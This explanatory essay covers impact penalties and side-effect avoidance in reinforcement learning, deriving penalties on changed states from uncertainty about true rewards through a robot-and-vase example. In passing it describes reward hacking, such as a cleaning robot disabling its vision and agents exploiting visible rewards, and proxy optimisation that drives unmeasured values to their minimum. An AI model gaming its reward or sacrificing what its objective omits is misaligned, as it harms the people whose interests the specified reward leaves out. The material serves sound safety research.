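# Why an Unknown Reward Leads to Penalties on Changing the World: The Logic of Side-Effect Avoidance in Reinforcement Learning

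## Background: rewards, states and side effects

Side-effect avoidance is a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions earn the most numerical reward. A side effect is a change that the agent causes but its task did not require, such as a delivery robot breaking a vase on its way across a room. Designers cannot list every such change in advance, and often they do not know how much people would mind it. Much of the research therefore studies impact penalties. An impact penalty is an amount that the designer subtracts from the reward, and it grows with how much the agent changes things. The reasoning is that if value depends on the state of the world, an agent that changes the state only a little can change that value only a little.

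### The agent, its reward and the vase

Reinforcement learning usually models the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. In Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, time runs in discrete steps. At each step the agent receives a representation of the state and picks an action. One step later it receives a reward, a single number, and enters a new state. A state describes the world at one moment, as the agent's model represents it. A policy specifies which action the agent takes in each state. The agent tries to maximise the return, which in the simplest case is the sum of its rewards.

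The running example is a robot that must carry a box across a room. The state records where the robot and the box are and whether a vase on the floor is intact, and each action is a single move. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small test environments from DeepMind, gives the agent a reward of 50 for reaching a goal and subtracts 1 for every step. If the robot's reward for reaching the goal is 10 instead, a four-step route that runs through the vase and breaks it is worth 6, while a six-step route around the vase is worth 4.

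Some tasks have no natural end, and a plain sum of rewards could then grow without limit. The usual remedy is to discount later rewards:

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots$$

The discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. When it is below 1, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 if $\gamma$ is 0.9. Discounting does not protect the vase, because at 0.9 the short route is still worth more than the long one (about 3.85 against 1.22). A vase might give its owner 0.3 at every step forever, which is worth 3 at the same rate. The example treats 6, 4 and the value of the vase as final totals.

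The 6 and the 4 are values of the specified reward (also called the proxy), the function that the designer wrote down and trains the agent on. Two states that differ only in the condition of the vase earn the same specified reward, so an agent that maximises it takes the short route, and would do so even if that route were worth only 4.01. The true reward is the function that would capture everything the designer cares about, and nobody has written it down. Suppose that under the true reward a broken vase is worth 0 and an intact one is worth an unknown amount $v$ between -5 and +5. It could be negative because the owner may want to be rid of the vase. The short route is then worth 6 whatever $v$ is, and the long route is worth $4 + v$.

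| Route | Specified reward | True total if v = -5 | if v = 0 | if v = 2 | if v = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, breaks the vase | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Long, leaves it intact | 4 | -1 | 4 | 6 | 9 |

The long route is better when $v$ is above 2, but a designer who knows only the range of $v$ cannot tell whether $v$ exceeds 2.

Leike and colleagues built this gap between specified and true reward into several of their environments. Each has a second scoring function that reflects what the designers want and that the agent never observes. In the side-effects environment, the agent has to push a box aside to reach the goal, and the second function subtracts 5 if the box ends up stuck against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner. Leike and colleagues trained two learning algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow. Both learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did poorly on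 the second function in the environments where the two differ. The researchers had expected this, because neither algorithm has a way to pursue a goal it cannot observe.

### Why a list of forbidden changes falls short

A designer who is worried about one vase can penalise the robot for breaking it. A penalty of 3 lowers the short route's total to 3, below the long route's 4, so the robot takes the long route. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the paper that gave the problem its usual form, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) started with the same box and vase, then asked about "many different kinds of 'vase'". The robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and it may not be feasible to identify and penalise every possible disruption. Anything the designer forgets is given a value of zero rather than treated as unknown, so the agent will sacrifice it for any gain,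 however small. Amodei and colleagues wrote that designers tend to formalise "perform task X" when they should have formalised something closer to "perform task X but avoid side effects to the extent possible."

An older approach is to list the forbidden changes. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) imagines a software agent that is ordered to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable files. To prevent this, Weld and Etzioni gave the agent hand-written constraints. A "dont-disturb" constraint names a condition that the agent must never make false, even on a direct order. A "restore" constraint names a condition that the agent must put right before it finishes, unless the order itself conflicts with it. Before the planner adds an action to its plan, it checks the action's effects against every "dont-disturb" constraint. If it finds a conflict, it can look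 for a way round, such as copying the file to tape first, or refuse the action. The checking takes little computation, but the agent protects only what somebody thought to write down. Weld and Etzioni also assumed that the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state and is the sole cause of change.

Leike and colleagues judged explicit lists of this kind "labor-intensive and brittle". To weigh one harm against another, the agent would also need a numerical penalty for each item, even if the list were complete. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) quotes Michael Littman and colleagues on how hard it is to put a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork.

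*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) splits the reward into a task part and an environment part. The task part covers the job the designer has in mind. The environment part covers how the agent should behave whatever the job is, and it is easier to get wrong because it has to deal with everything else that might happen. Like Amodei and colleagues, Lindner and colleagues relate this difficulty to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. The frame problem arises because a model of an action has to cover what stays the same as well as what changes.

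It may be possible to handle the environment part once for many tasks. Amodei and colleagues point out that a painting robot and a cleaning robot have different jobs, but both should probably avoid knocking over furniture. They also see a reason to be wary of change in general, since side effects tend to move the world away from a status quo that may reflect human preferences, and so are likely to be negative on average.

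That remark applies to the vase. If every value of $v$ between -5 and +5 were equally likely, the average would be 0 and the short route would be better by 2. But somebody probably chose the vase, put it there and kept it, so positive values are more likely than negative ones. The average still has to exceed 2 before the longer route is better, and it may not. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) turned the remark into a method of inference. In its test room, a person named Alice has already walked around without breaking the vase, so the robot infers that broken vases are bad. But the state of a room reflects accidents as well as preferences, and the robot cannot always tell them apart. For example, it also infers a slight preference for carpets, because the paths to the door usually cross some.

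Side effects differ from reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward through a trick that defeats the reward's purpose. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for an absence of messes might disable its own vision. A robot that causes a side effect while delivering a box does complete its task, but it harms something the reward leaves out.

### What a reward can depend on

A reward can depend on the state, the action or the whole history. If it depends only on the state, an intact vase earns the same amount whatever happened earlier. The penalty of 1 per step is a reward that depends on the action. To see how history can matter, suppose the robot breaks the vase and replaces it with an identical one before the owner comes home. The final state is the same as if the vase had never been broken, so if only states matter, the owner has lost nothing. An owner who was attached to the original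 vase would disagree, because they care about what happened to it as well as the final state.

In the standard theory, rewards do not depend on histories. Abel and colleagues allow the reward to be a function of a state, of a state and an action, or of a state, an action and the next state. Such rewards are usually called Markov rewards. Some ordinary tasks do not fit this definition. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), an agent on a grid earns 1 for going to a coffee machine and then to an office, so its position in the office does not determine whether it has earned the reward. In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019), serving food earns a reward only if the server washed their hands beforehand and has done nothing since to dirty them.

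Enlarging the state can often fix this. If the state records whether a coffee order is still open, the reward for bringing coffee becomes Markov again. Lindner and colleagues note that the state can also include the agent's last action. Whether a preference is about states or histories therefore depends partly on what the state description contains.

Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks have no Markov reward if the definition of the state is left unchanged. In one of their examples, there are two states and two actions, and the designer accepts every policy except the one that takes the second action in both states. For instance, a robot might be allowed to cut a corner in either of two rooms but not in both. If the three acceptable policies must all be optimal, the second action has to be as good as the first in each state, which makes the unacceptable policy optimal too. If the designer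 only requires each acceptable policy to beat the unacceptable one, a suitable reward can make the second action earn slightly less than the first in both states.

The argument for penalising changed states assumes that the unknown part of what people value is a utility over states, a function that gives each state a value regardless of how it was reached. In the example, only the intact vase has the value $v$. The negative reward for each step does depend on the action, but the designer knows it because it is part of the specified reward.

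### Baseline and deviation measure

If a designer cannot list the harmful changes, the obvious alternative is to penalise change itself. Stuart Armstrong's *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012) sketches an AI that maximises a limited utility while minimising a penalty for its effect on the world. Amodei and colleagues cite that discussion as an earlier version of the problem.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, broke such penalties down into two choices, which a designer can make separately. The baseline is the state or course of events with which one compares the agent's effects. The deviation measure is the rule that turns the difference between the actual state and the baseline into a number. Lindner and colleagues write the general form as

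$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda \, d(s_t, b_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the state at time $t$, $R_{\text{spec}}$ the specified reward, $b_t$ the baseline and $d$ the deviation measure. The penalty weight $\lambda$ sets how much one unit of deviation costs the agent.

Suppose the baseline is the room as the robot found it, and the penalty, applied once at the end, is $\lambda$ for each object the robot has moved or broken. The short route affects the box and the vase, so it scores $6 - 2\lambda$. The long route affects only the box, so it scores $4 - \lambda$. The robot prefers the long route when $\lambda$ is above 2. If $\lambda$ is above 4, however, even the long route scores less than 0, the score for leaving the robot switched off. Lindner and colleagues warn that the range of useful weights can be narrow and that a designer can miss it. For example, a designer who starts at 4.5 and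 lowers $\lambda$ in steps of 3 goes from a robot that does nothing to one that breaks the vase.

Nobody had to assign a value to the vase here, and the same weight would cover many other objects in the room. A weighted penalty also allows changes that the task requires. Krakovna and colleagues compare the vase with an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. A strict rule that the agent must always be able to return to the starting state would forbid making the omelette, however large the reward. A penalty can outweigh the small gain from walking through a vase and still be smaller than the large gain from cooking.

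Researchers still use this scheme. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes the side-effects literature as typically penalising departures from a baseline, often one in which the agent takes no action. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on one such penalty but replaces the fixed $\lambda$ with a weight that the method adjusts as it runs, which gives formal guarantees on how often violations occur.

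### Where the positions differ

Researchers mainly disagree about what the agent should hold fixed. It could keep the states it visits close to those of a reference policy, one that people trust to behave acceptably. It could keep states within reach, in which case moving the vase may be harmless but breaking it is not. It could also preserve attainable utility, which is how well it could do at a given goal if it pursued that goal from the present state. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), want the agent to preserve attainable utility for the true reward, so that designers can still correct a mistake in the specified one. Amodei and colleagues also raised the possibility of an agent that works with a probability distribution over rewards from the start.

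Other questions apply to several of these proposals. One is whether to compare the room with how it was or with how it would have been without the robot. Another is whether value really depends on the state and, if so, on which description of it. Amodei and colleagues observed that a spinning fan may count as constant or as constantly changing, depending on how one represents it. It is also doubtful that a measure of change can work without any knowledge of what people want. Victoria Krakovna said on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021) that a useful measure of that kind is probably impossible. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the mass of its waste, and so may choose a process that releases little waste, most of it toxic. Finally, it is unclear whether limiting change would be enough for an agent that acts through software tools, like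 the one with the full disk that Weld and Etzioni imagined.

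## Why an unknown utility over states leads to a penalty on changed states

The designer of the delivery robot does not know what the vase is worth, but does know that its value lies between -5 and +5. From that range, the designer can work out the most harm the robot could do by breaking it. The same reasoning applies to any utility over states, provided that the designer can bound how fast value changes from one state to another. It leads to the formula that Lindner and colleagues use for impact penalties.

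### Limiting how fast value can change

Let $u(s)$ be the unknown utility of a state $s$, and let $d(s, s')$ be the distance between two states. Suppose that utility changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance:

$$|u(s) - u(s')| \le L \, d(s, s')$$

Such a function is Lipschitz continuous with Lipschitz constant $L$. If an agent leaves the world in state $s'$ when it would otherwise have been in state $s$, the loss in utility is at most $L$ times the distance between the two states. This bound holds for every utility that satisfies the assumption, so the designer does not need to know the true one.

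In the example, suppose two rooms that differ only in whether the vase is broken are one unit apart. The distance doesn't include the box, because both routes deliver it and the specified reward already accounts for that. Since $v$ lies between -5 and +5, $L$ is 5, and breaking the vase can lower utility by at most 5. If the designer places a vase with a chipped rim 0.2 units from an intact one, chipping it can lower utility by at most 1.

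### When the outcome is uncertain

A robot often cannot be sure which state it will bring about. Suppose a third route is worth 5 but passes so close to the vase that the robot knocks it over one time in ten. The designer then has to compare the probability distribution over states after the robot takes this route with the baseline distribution, in which the vase is certainly intact. They differ in value by the difference in their expected utilities, where expected utility is the average utility of the states weighted by their probabilities.

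Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009), in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*, studied a family of distances that measure this. For a class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions and two distributions $P$ and $Q$, they define

$$\gamma_{\mathcal{F}}(P, Q) = \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \left| \mathbb{E}_P f - \mathbb{E}_Q f \right|$$

where "sup" stands for the largest value the expression can reach or approach. If the functions $f$ are utilities, this is the largest change in expected utility that any utility in the class allows.

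For the class of all utilities with Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest possible expected loss is $L$ times the Wasserstein distance, written $W_1$. One distribution can be turned into the other by moving probability between states. Each move contributes the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels, and $W_1$ is the smallest total that any set of moves can achieve. On the third route, a tenth of the probability travels one unit, from the intact vase to the broken one. The distance is therefore 0.1, and the expected loss is at most $5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$.

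The amount of probability moved and the distance it moves limit the change in expected utility. Moving an amount $m$ of probability from $s$ to $s'$ changes expected utility by $m\,(u(s') - u(s))$, which is at most $m L \, d(s, s')$ in size. The total change is therefore at most $L$ times the sum of $m \, d(s, s')$ over all the moves, and the plan with the smallest sum gives the lowest such limit. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem shows that no lower limit holds for the whole class, so a designer who knows only $L$ cannot rule out a loss of that size.

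If the designer has no measure of distance between states and knows only that utility lies between 0 and 1, the largest possible change in expected utility equals the total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. (Sriperumbudur and colleagues let the functions range from -1 to 1, which doubles the figure.) On the third route, the event "the vase is broken" has probability 0.1 instead of 0, so the total variation distance is also 0.1. Total variation is the Wasserstein distance when every two different states are one unit apart, so a chipped vase is as far from an intact one as a shattered vase is.

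These calculations treat the final state as all that matters. If the owner enjoys the vase at every step, it also matters when the robot breaks it. One can then compare the occupancy measures of two policies, which record the share of discounted time that each policy spends in each state. *How does Your RL Agent Explore?* (2024) notes that every policy of the usual kind, in which the choice of action depends only on the current state, has its own occupancy measure. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) contains the matching bound. If the reward at each step changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the returns of two policies with occupancy measures $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ differ by at most

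$$\frac{L}{1 - \gamma} \, W_1(\rho_1, \rho_2)$$

For example, suppose the vase is worth at most 0.5 per step and the discount rate $\gamma$ is 0.9, so that the factor in front is 5. If the vase is broken from the third step onwards, the robot spends 81% of its discounted time in a room with a broken vase, so the loss is at most 4.05. If the robot breaks the vase ten steps later, the bound falls to about 1.41.

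### Utilities built from known features

It can be hard to define a distance between entire rooms. Designers may find it easier to list features, such as the number of intact vases or the position of the rug. Let $\phi(s)$ be the list of feature values in state $s$, and suppose that $u(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, a sum in which each feature counts with an unknown weight. Then

$$|\mathbb{E}_P u - \mathbb{E}_Q u| = |w \cdot (\mathbb{E}_P \phi - \mathbb{E}_Q \phi)| \le \|w\| \, \|\mathbb{E}_P \phi - \mathbb{E}_Q \phi\|$$

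where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. The change in expected utility is at most the size of the weights times the change in the average features.

This form of the argument goes back at least to *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004), which used it for a different purpose. Abbeel and Ng wanted a program to learn a task such as driving from an expert's demonstrations. They could drive competently, but did not believe they could write down how a good driver trades off following distance, lane changes and the safety of pedestrians. They therefore assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether the car has just collided with another one, with unknown weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. For each policy they computed the feature expectations, the expected discounted totals of the features.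 If the learner's feature expectations are within $\epsilon$ of the expert's, its return is also within $\epsilon$ of the expert's, whatever the weights.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm looks for such a policy in rounds. In each round, it finds the weights for which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin, then trains a new policy that is optimal for those weights. It stops when the margin is at most $\epsilon$. They proved that the number of rounds grows only slightly faster than the number of features. The guarantee holds even if the algorithm never recovers the expert's true weights.

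To apply this to side effects, the designer replaces the expert with the baseline. If the robot keeps the average features close to those of the undisturbed room, it cannot greatly change any utility built from those features, as long as the weights are limited. Abbeel and Ng showed that if the features miss a small part of the reward, the learner's performance suffers only in proportion to that part. But if no feature records the vase's condition, the missing part may be as large as 5.

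Averages can also hide changes. Suppose the robot pushes a chair one metre to the left or one metre to the right, with equal probability. The chair's average position is unchanged, although it never ends up where the owner left it. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field, describes a measure that avoids this problem by finding the largest change in any feature for each possible outcome, then averaging these changes. For the chair, this gives one metre.

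The limit on the weights determines how the penalty combines several changes. If each weight can be as large as $c$, the worst case gives every changed feature a weight of that size. The penalty is then $c$ times the sum of the changes, which is the familiar penalty for each object moved or broken. If the absolute values of all the weights add up to at most $c$, the worst case puts all the weight on the feature that changed most, so the penalty is $c$ times the largest change. After breaking one vase, the robot could then break a second without increasing the penalty.

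A version of the feature bound also appears in the training of language models on human feedback, where a reward model learned from people's judgements scores text and the language model learns to produce text that scores well. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) treats the reward model's error as an unknown weighted sum of features. Assuming the worst case leads to a penalty on how far a text's features lie from their average under a reference model. The penalty is larger in directions where the reference model's outputs rarely vary. In a room, such a penalty would be small for moving a door that people open all day and much larger for moving a vase that nobody touches.

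### Turning the worst case into a penalty

Let $R(\pi)$ be the specified return of a policy $\pi$, let $P_\pi$ be the distribution over states that it leads to, and let $Q$ be the baseline distribution. A cautious designer might choose the policy that does best after subtracting the largest loss it could cause:

$$\max_\pi \Big[ R(\pi) + \min_u \big( \mathbb{E}_{P_\pi} u - \mathbb{E}_Q u \big) \Big]$$

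The minimum runs over all utilities with Lipschitz constant $L$. If $u$ belongs to this class, so does $-u$, which turns every gain into a loss of the same size. The largest possible loss is therefore equal to the largest possible change, which is $L \, W_1(P_\pi, Q)$. The designer's problem becomes

$$\max_\pi \big[ R(\pi) - L \, W_1(P_\pi, Q) \big]$$

The unknown utility no longer appears in the expression, which is now the specified reward minus an impact penalty. The Wasserstein distance is the deviation measure, and $L$ is the penalty weight.

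| Route | Specified reward | Distance from baseline | Reward minus 5 × distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, breaks the vase | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Third, squeezes past the vase | 5 | 0.1 | 4.5 |
| Long, leaves it intact | 4 | 0 | 4 |

If only the short and long routes exist, the short one scores 1 and the long one scores 4, so the robot takes the long one. The designer does not need the exact figure of 5, because any penalty above 2 for the vase leads to the same choice. If the designer knew that $v$ was between -1 and +1, the penalty would be 1 and the robot would take the short route, which would score 5. That choice would be correct, since no value of $v$ in this range justifies the detour.

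The argument only works if the designer measures losses from the baseline. In the earlier table of true totals, the short route is always worth 6, while the long route is worth -1 in the worst case, so a designer who wanted the best worst-case total would choose the short route. That table assigns 0 to the broken vase, whereas the calculation here assigns 0 to the intact vase. For any single value of $v$, this difference shifts both totals by the same amount and doesn't affect which route is better. But the shift depends on $v$, so it can change which route has the better worst case.

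Measuring from the baseline shows how much worse off the owner could be than if the robot had left the vase alone. An owner who wanted to be rid of the vase therefore counts as having lost nothing when it stays. Nothing in the mathematics justifies treating damage as worse than a missed improvement, so the designer has to supply a reason, such as the view of Amodei and colleagues that side effects tend to be negative.

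In exchange, the designer gets a guarantee. Leaving the robot switched off scores 0, and the long route scores 4. If the specified reward is correct for the box and the Lipschitz assumption holds, the long route leaves the owner at least 4 points better off than leaving the robot off, whatever the vase is worth.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) derive a penalty in the same way in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They take the worst case over all rewards that correlate with the specified one to a given degree, and obtain a penalty on departing from a reference policy. They too fix a zero point, by requiring every candidate reward to give the reference policy the same average value. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the worst-case reward uses only a few of them, so the designer can see which errors the policy guards against.

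*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) proves a much more general result, which covers any convex penalty on the occupancy measure. A penalty is convex if its value for a mixture of two occupancy measures is never more than the same mixture of its values for each. Maximising the reward minus such a penalty is equivalent to a game against an imagined opponent. The opponent replaces the specified reward with one that makes the agent's best return low, but incurs its own penalty for departing from the original. The policy that is optimal under the agent's penalty is also optimal for the opponent's chosen reward. If the agent's penalty is $\lambda$ times a distance, the opponent can change the reward without penalty up to a limit set by $\lambda$, but no further. For other choices of the agent's penalty, the opponent's penalty rises gradually.

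Conversely, a designer who chooses a convex penalty for some other reason has implicitly chosen a set of possible errors in the reward. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) derives these errors for a common penalty on changes in action probabilities. If the reference policy takes an action with probability $\pi_0$ and the new policy takes it with probability $\pi$, the opponent lowers its reward by $\frac{1}{\beta} \log (\pi / \pi_0)$, where a smaller $\beta$ means a stronger penalty. Suppose the reference policy takes the short and long routes equally often, and the new policy takes the short one 90% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the opponent lowers the reward of the short route by 0.59 and raises that of the long route by 1.61. These changes would be the same if there were no vase, so a penalty on action probabilities can protect the vase only indirectly, through what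 the reference policy does.

### The meaning of the penalty weight

In the derivation, the penalty weight $\lambda$ equals $L$, the most that one unit of change could matter. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (2021) has a similar result for a penalty on the policy's action probabilities. If the true reward can lie anywhere within a given radius of the specified one, that radius becomes the penalty weight. The paper states the general result as "policy regularization is equivalent to reward uncertainty".

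Lindner and colleagues discuss several ways to interpret the weight. They quote Turner and colleagues, who say it loosely expresses how far the designer thinks the specified reward might be wrong. The weight also converts units, so a designer who measures distance in centimetres instead of metres has to make it 100 times smaller. It can also be a Lagrange multiplier, the number that makes a penalty have the same effect as a fixed limit on change. In the example, a limit of 0.1 units leads the robot to take the third route, and so does any weight between about 1.1 and 10. A limit of zero rules out every route except the long one, and a penalty has the same effect only if the weight is above 10. A designer who forbids all risk to the vase is therefore acting as if the vase might be worth more than 10, which is twice its highest possible value.

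A correct penalty weight does not limit the total damage. If breaking a thousand vases earned a specified reward of 10,000, a penalty of 5,000 would not prevent it. The robot should break the vases if that reward is correct, but a reward that large may be a mistake. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) deals with this by capping the task reward and making it fairly easy to get close to the cap. The penalty has no cap, so a sufficiently large impact is never worth it.

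The designer can also choose a degree of caution between the average and the worst case. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, consider language-model training in which the reward $r$ has a probability distribution instead of a single value. The cautious version of their formula replaces it with

$$\tilde{r} = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

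A very large $\beta$ gives the average of the possible rewards, and a $\beta$ close to zero gives the worst one. Suppose that breaking the vase is equally likely to change utility by -5 or +5. The average is 0 and the worst case is -5. With $\beta = 10$, the formula gives a penalty of about 1.2, which is too small to make the robot take the long route instead of the short one. With $\beta = 5$, the penalty is about 2.2, which is just enough.

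### Why the distance matters

The argument fails without the Lipschitz assumption. Sriperumbudur and colleagues proved that if the class contains every possible function, the distance between two distributions is zero when they are identical and infinite otherwise. Whatever the change, some utility in such a class gives it enormous importance, so the worst-case loss from changing anything is unlimited.

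Limiting the range of the utility makes the penalty finite, but the robot may still break the vase. Suppose the designer knows only that the utilities of any two states differ by at most 5. The penalty is then 5 times the total variation distance. Suppose also that the long route drags a rug one centimetre across the floor, while the short route breaks the vase but doesn't move the rug. Each route is certain to end in a state that differs from the baseline, so each receives the full penalty of 5. After the penalty, the short route scores 1 and the long route scores -1, so the robot breaks the vase, as it would have done without penalties. The penalties are equal because the designer's assumption allows for an owner who cares as much about the exact position of the rug as about the vase.

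Using a distance between states rules out such an owner. If moving the rug one centimetre counts as 0.01 units, the long route loses only 0.05 and scores 3.95, well above the short route's 1. Choosing this distance means making a value judgement that this shift of the rug matters at most a hundredth as much as a broken vase could. The designer still has to say roughly how much different changes could matter, though not whether vases are good or bad.

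A distance based on physical size will often get this wrong. Changing one digit of an account number in a file is a tiny physical change that may cost the owner a lot. *Dual-Frontier* (2026), which studies when an agent can rely on its learned model of the world, calls the Lipschitz assumption "indispensable" for a bound of this kind, because without it a small error in the state may cause a large error in value. It would be better to choose a distance that counts the digit as a large change than to raise $L$ until it covers the digit, because the higher $L$ would also penalize moving the rug so heavily that the robot would rarely do it.

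Naiff and Goel describe the opposite error. An AI calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that within a billion years this will greatly change the planets' orbits. If the distance between states depends on how much mass moves, killing every human counts as a trivial change by comparison. Even a distance that weighted changes more sensibly could work poorly in a chaotic world, where small actions eventually change almost everything.

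Armstrong and Levinstein proposed a measure that needs no distance between states. The designer, or an AI, chooses a large set of utility functions that should include roughly everything humans might care about, plus many others in case something was overlooked. For each utility, the measure compares the expected value if the AI is switched on with the expected value if it never is, and the penalty is the largest difference. The comparison can also take other facts about the world into account. This penalty has the same form as the definition by Sriperumbudur and colleagues, with the chosen set as the class of functions. The designer must leave out utilities that depend directly on whether the AI is on, because even a harmless AI would change them, and can also leave out the utility of the owner who is obsessed with the rug. But if the set omits a utility that people do have, the penalty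 may fail to protect what they care about, and each utility added as a precaution can make the agent more reluctant to act.

### Forgone improvements

The Lipschitz bound limits equally how much a change can improve the world and how much it can harm it, and the penalty discourages both kinds of change. If $v$ is -5, the long route is worth -1 and the short route 6, so the detour leaves the owner 7 worse off. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that discovers a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost while doing its other work. The agent should do so, but an impact penalty would discourage it.

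A designer who knows more can make the penalty less symmetric. Suppose $v$ lies between -1 and +5. Breaking an intact vase could then reduce utility by as much as 5, and mending a broken one by at most 1, so the worst-case penalties are 5 and 1. Setting these penalties requires some knowledge of which changes people would welcome, which a measure of the amount of change does not provide.

Adjusting the weight may not solve the problem. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests this in several gridworlds. The researchers trained one agent to behave safely and then froze it, trained a second on the visible reward, which it learned to exploit, and trained a third on the true reward. They then penalised each agent for how far its occupancy measure differed from the frozen agent's. In many cases, no positive weight on this penalty ranked the third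 agent above both of the others.

Suppose, for example, that the third agent earns 2 more visible reward than the frozen agent and is at a distance of 1 from it, while the agent that exploits the reward earns 8 more than the frozen agent and is at a distance of 2 from it. The third agent beats the frozen agent only if the weight is below 2, but it beats the exploiting agent only if the weight is above 6, so a weight high enough to prevent the exploitation also rules out the improvement.

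### Empowerment as a rival measure

An agent can be dangerous because of what it is able to do, even before it changes anything. For example, Amodei and colleagues would prefer a cleaning robot to leave its bucket of water outside a room of sensitive electronics, whether or not it plans to use the water. One measure of this potential influence is empowerment, the largest amount of information that an agent's possible actions can carry about its future state. An agent locked in a small room has low empowerment, but it has more if it holds a key. Researchers usually reward agents for increasing their empowerment, which leads the agents to pick up keys and stay away from walls. To limit side effects, a designer could penalise empowerment instead.

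Amodei and colleagues explain why penalizing empowerment would not quite work. Empowerment measures how precisely the agent controls its environment, whereas side effects depend on how much the environment changes. An agent that can only choose whether to press a button that cuts the power to a million houses has at most one bit of empowerment, the same as a robot that can only choose whether to move a pen. Conversely, if somebody in the room writes down everything the agent does, the agent has maximal empowerment, although its only effect may be some ink on paper.

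A penalty based on distances between states gets these cases right if the distances are sensible. If each house without power counts as one unit, pressing the button changes the world by a million units, and the penalty is a million times $L$. The notes on paper might count as a small fraction of a unit. The worst-case argument alone would not achieve this, because under total variation, pressing the button and moving the pen are each a distance of 1 from doing nothing and so receive the same penalty.

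The distance penalty misses some of what empowerment is meant to capture, because it stays at zero while the agent merely has access to the button or stands among the electronics with its bucket of water. To include such potential effects, a designer could measure the greatest distance between any two outcomes the agent could bring about, which would be about a million units for the button. But Amodei and colleagues point out that an agent penalised for empowerment might destroy a vase just to remove the option of breaking it later, and penalising this greatest distance has the same drawback. A penalty on changed states gives no such incentive, because the agent incurs it only if it breaks the vase.

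## The case for keeping states close to those of a trusted policy

The worst-case argument for penalising changes to the state rests on the harm a change could do. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) argue in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that we should also expect actual harm, because an agent that keeps optimising an incomplete reward tends to take resources away from whatever the reward leaves out.

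### What happens to the attributes a reward omits

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a state is a list of attributes, and the person's utility rises with each of them. A constraint limits how much of everything the world can hold at once, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The robot maximises a proxy that includes only some of the attributes. The model doesn't specify how the robot does this, but assumes that it eventually raises the proxy as high as the constraint allows.

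Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer cares about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only ad revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure than well-being. Suppose no attribute can fall below 0, and the system starts with ad revenue and engagement at 1 and the other two at 7. Utility is then 16. As the system shifts resources towards the proxy, all four attributes may pass through 5, where utility reaches its maximum of 20. But the proxy can still rise until ad revenue and engagement are each about 7.07 and the other two are 0, by which point utility has fallen to 14.1.

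If the process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute must be at its lowest value. Otherwise the robot could lower one of them slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher. Ending at the lowest values may be harmless if they are tolerable. But the main theorem shows that for any level of utility, however low, the robot eventually drives utility to that level or below if the lowest value of even one omitted attribute is low enough.

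This holds for every incomplete proxy if and only if, for each level of utility, the possible states that reach that level form a compact set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. The condition holds when each attribute has diminishing returns, given some further assumptions about the form of the utility and the constraint. It fails when attributes trade at a constant rate. For example, if utility is the sum of two attributes and the constraint limits that same sum, the robot can raise one and lower the other forever without loss of utility.

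Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then suppose that the robot can hold every omitted attribute at its starting value, and that the proxy assigns the remaining attributes the same utility the person would with the omitted ones fixed there. While the omitted attributes stay fixed, the proxy equals the person's utility in every state the robot can reach, so raising one raises the other. The proof does not assume that the person wants more of each attribute, so it also covers the vase, whose value $v$ may be negative. Among routes that leave the vase intact, the one with the highest specified reward is best for any $v$.

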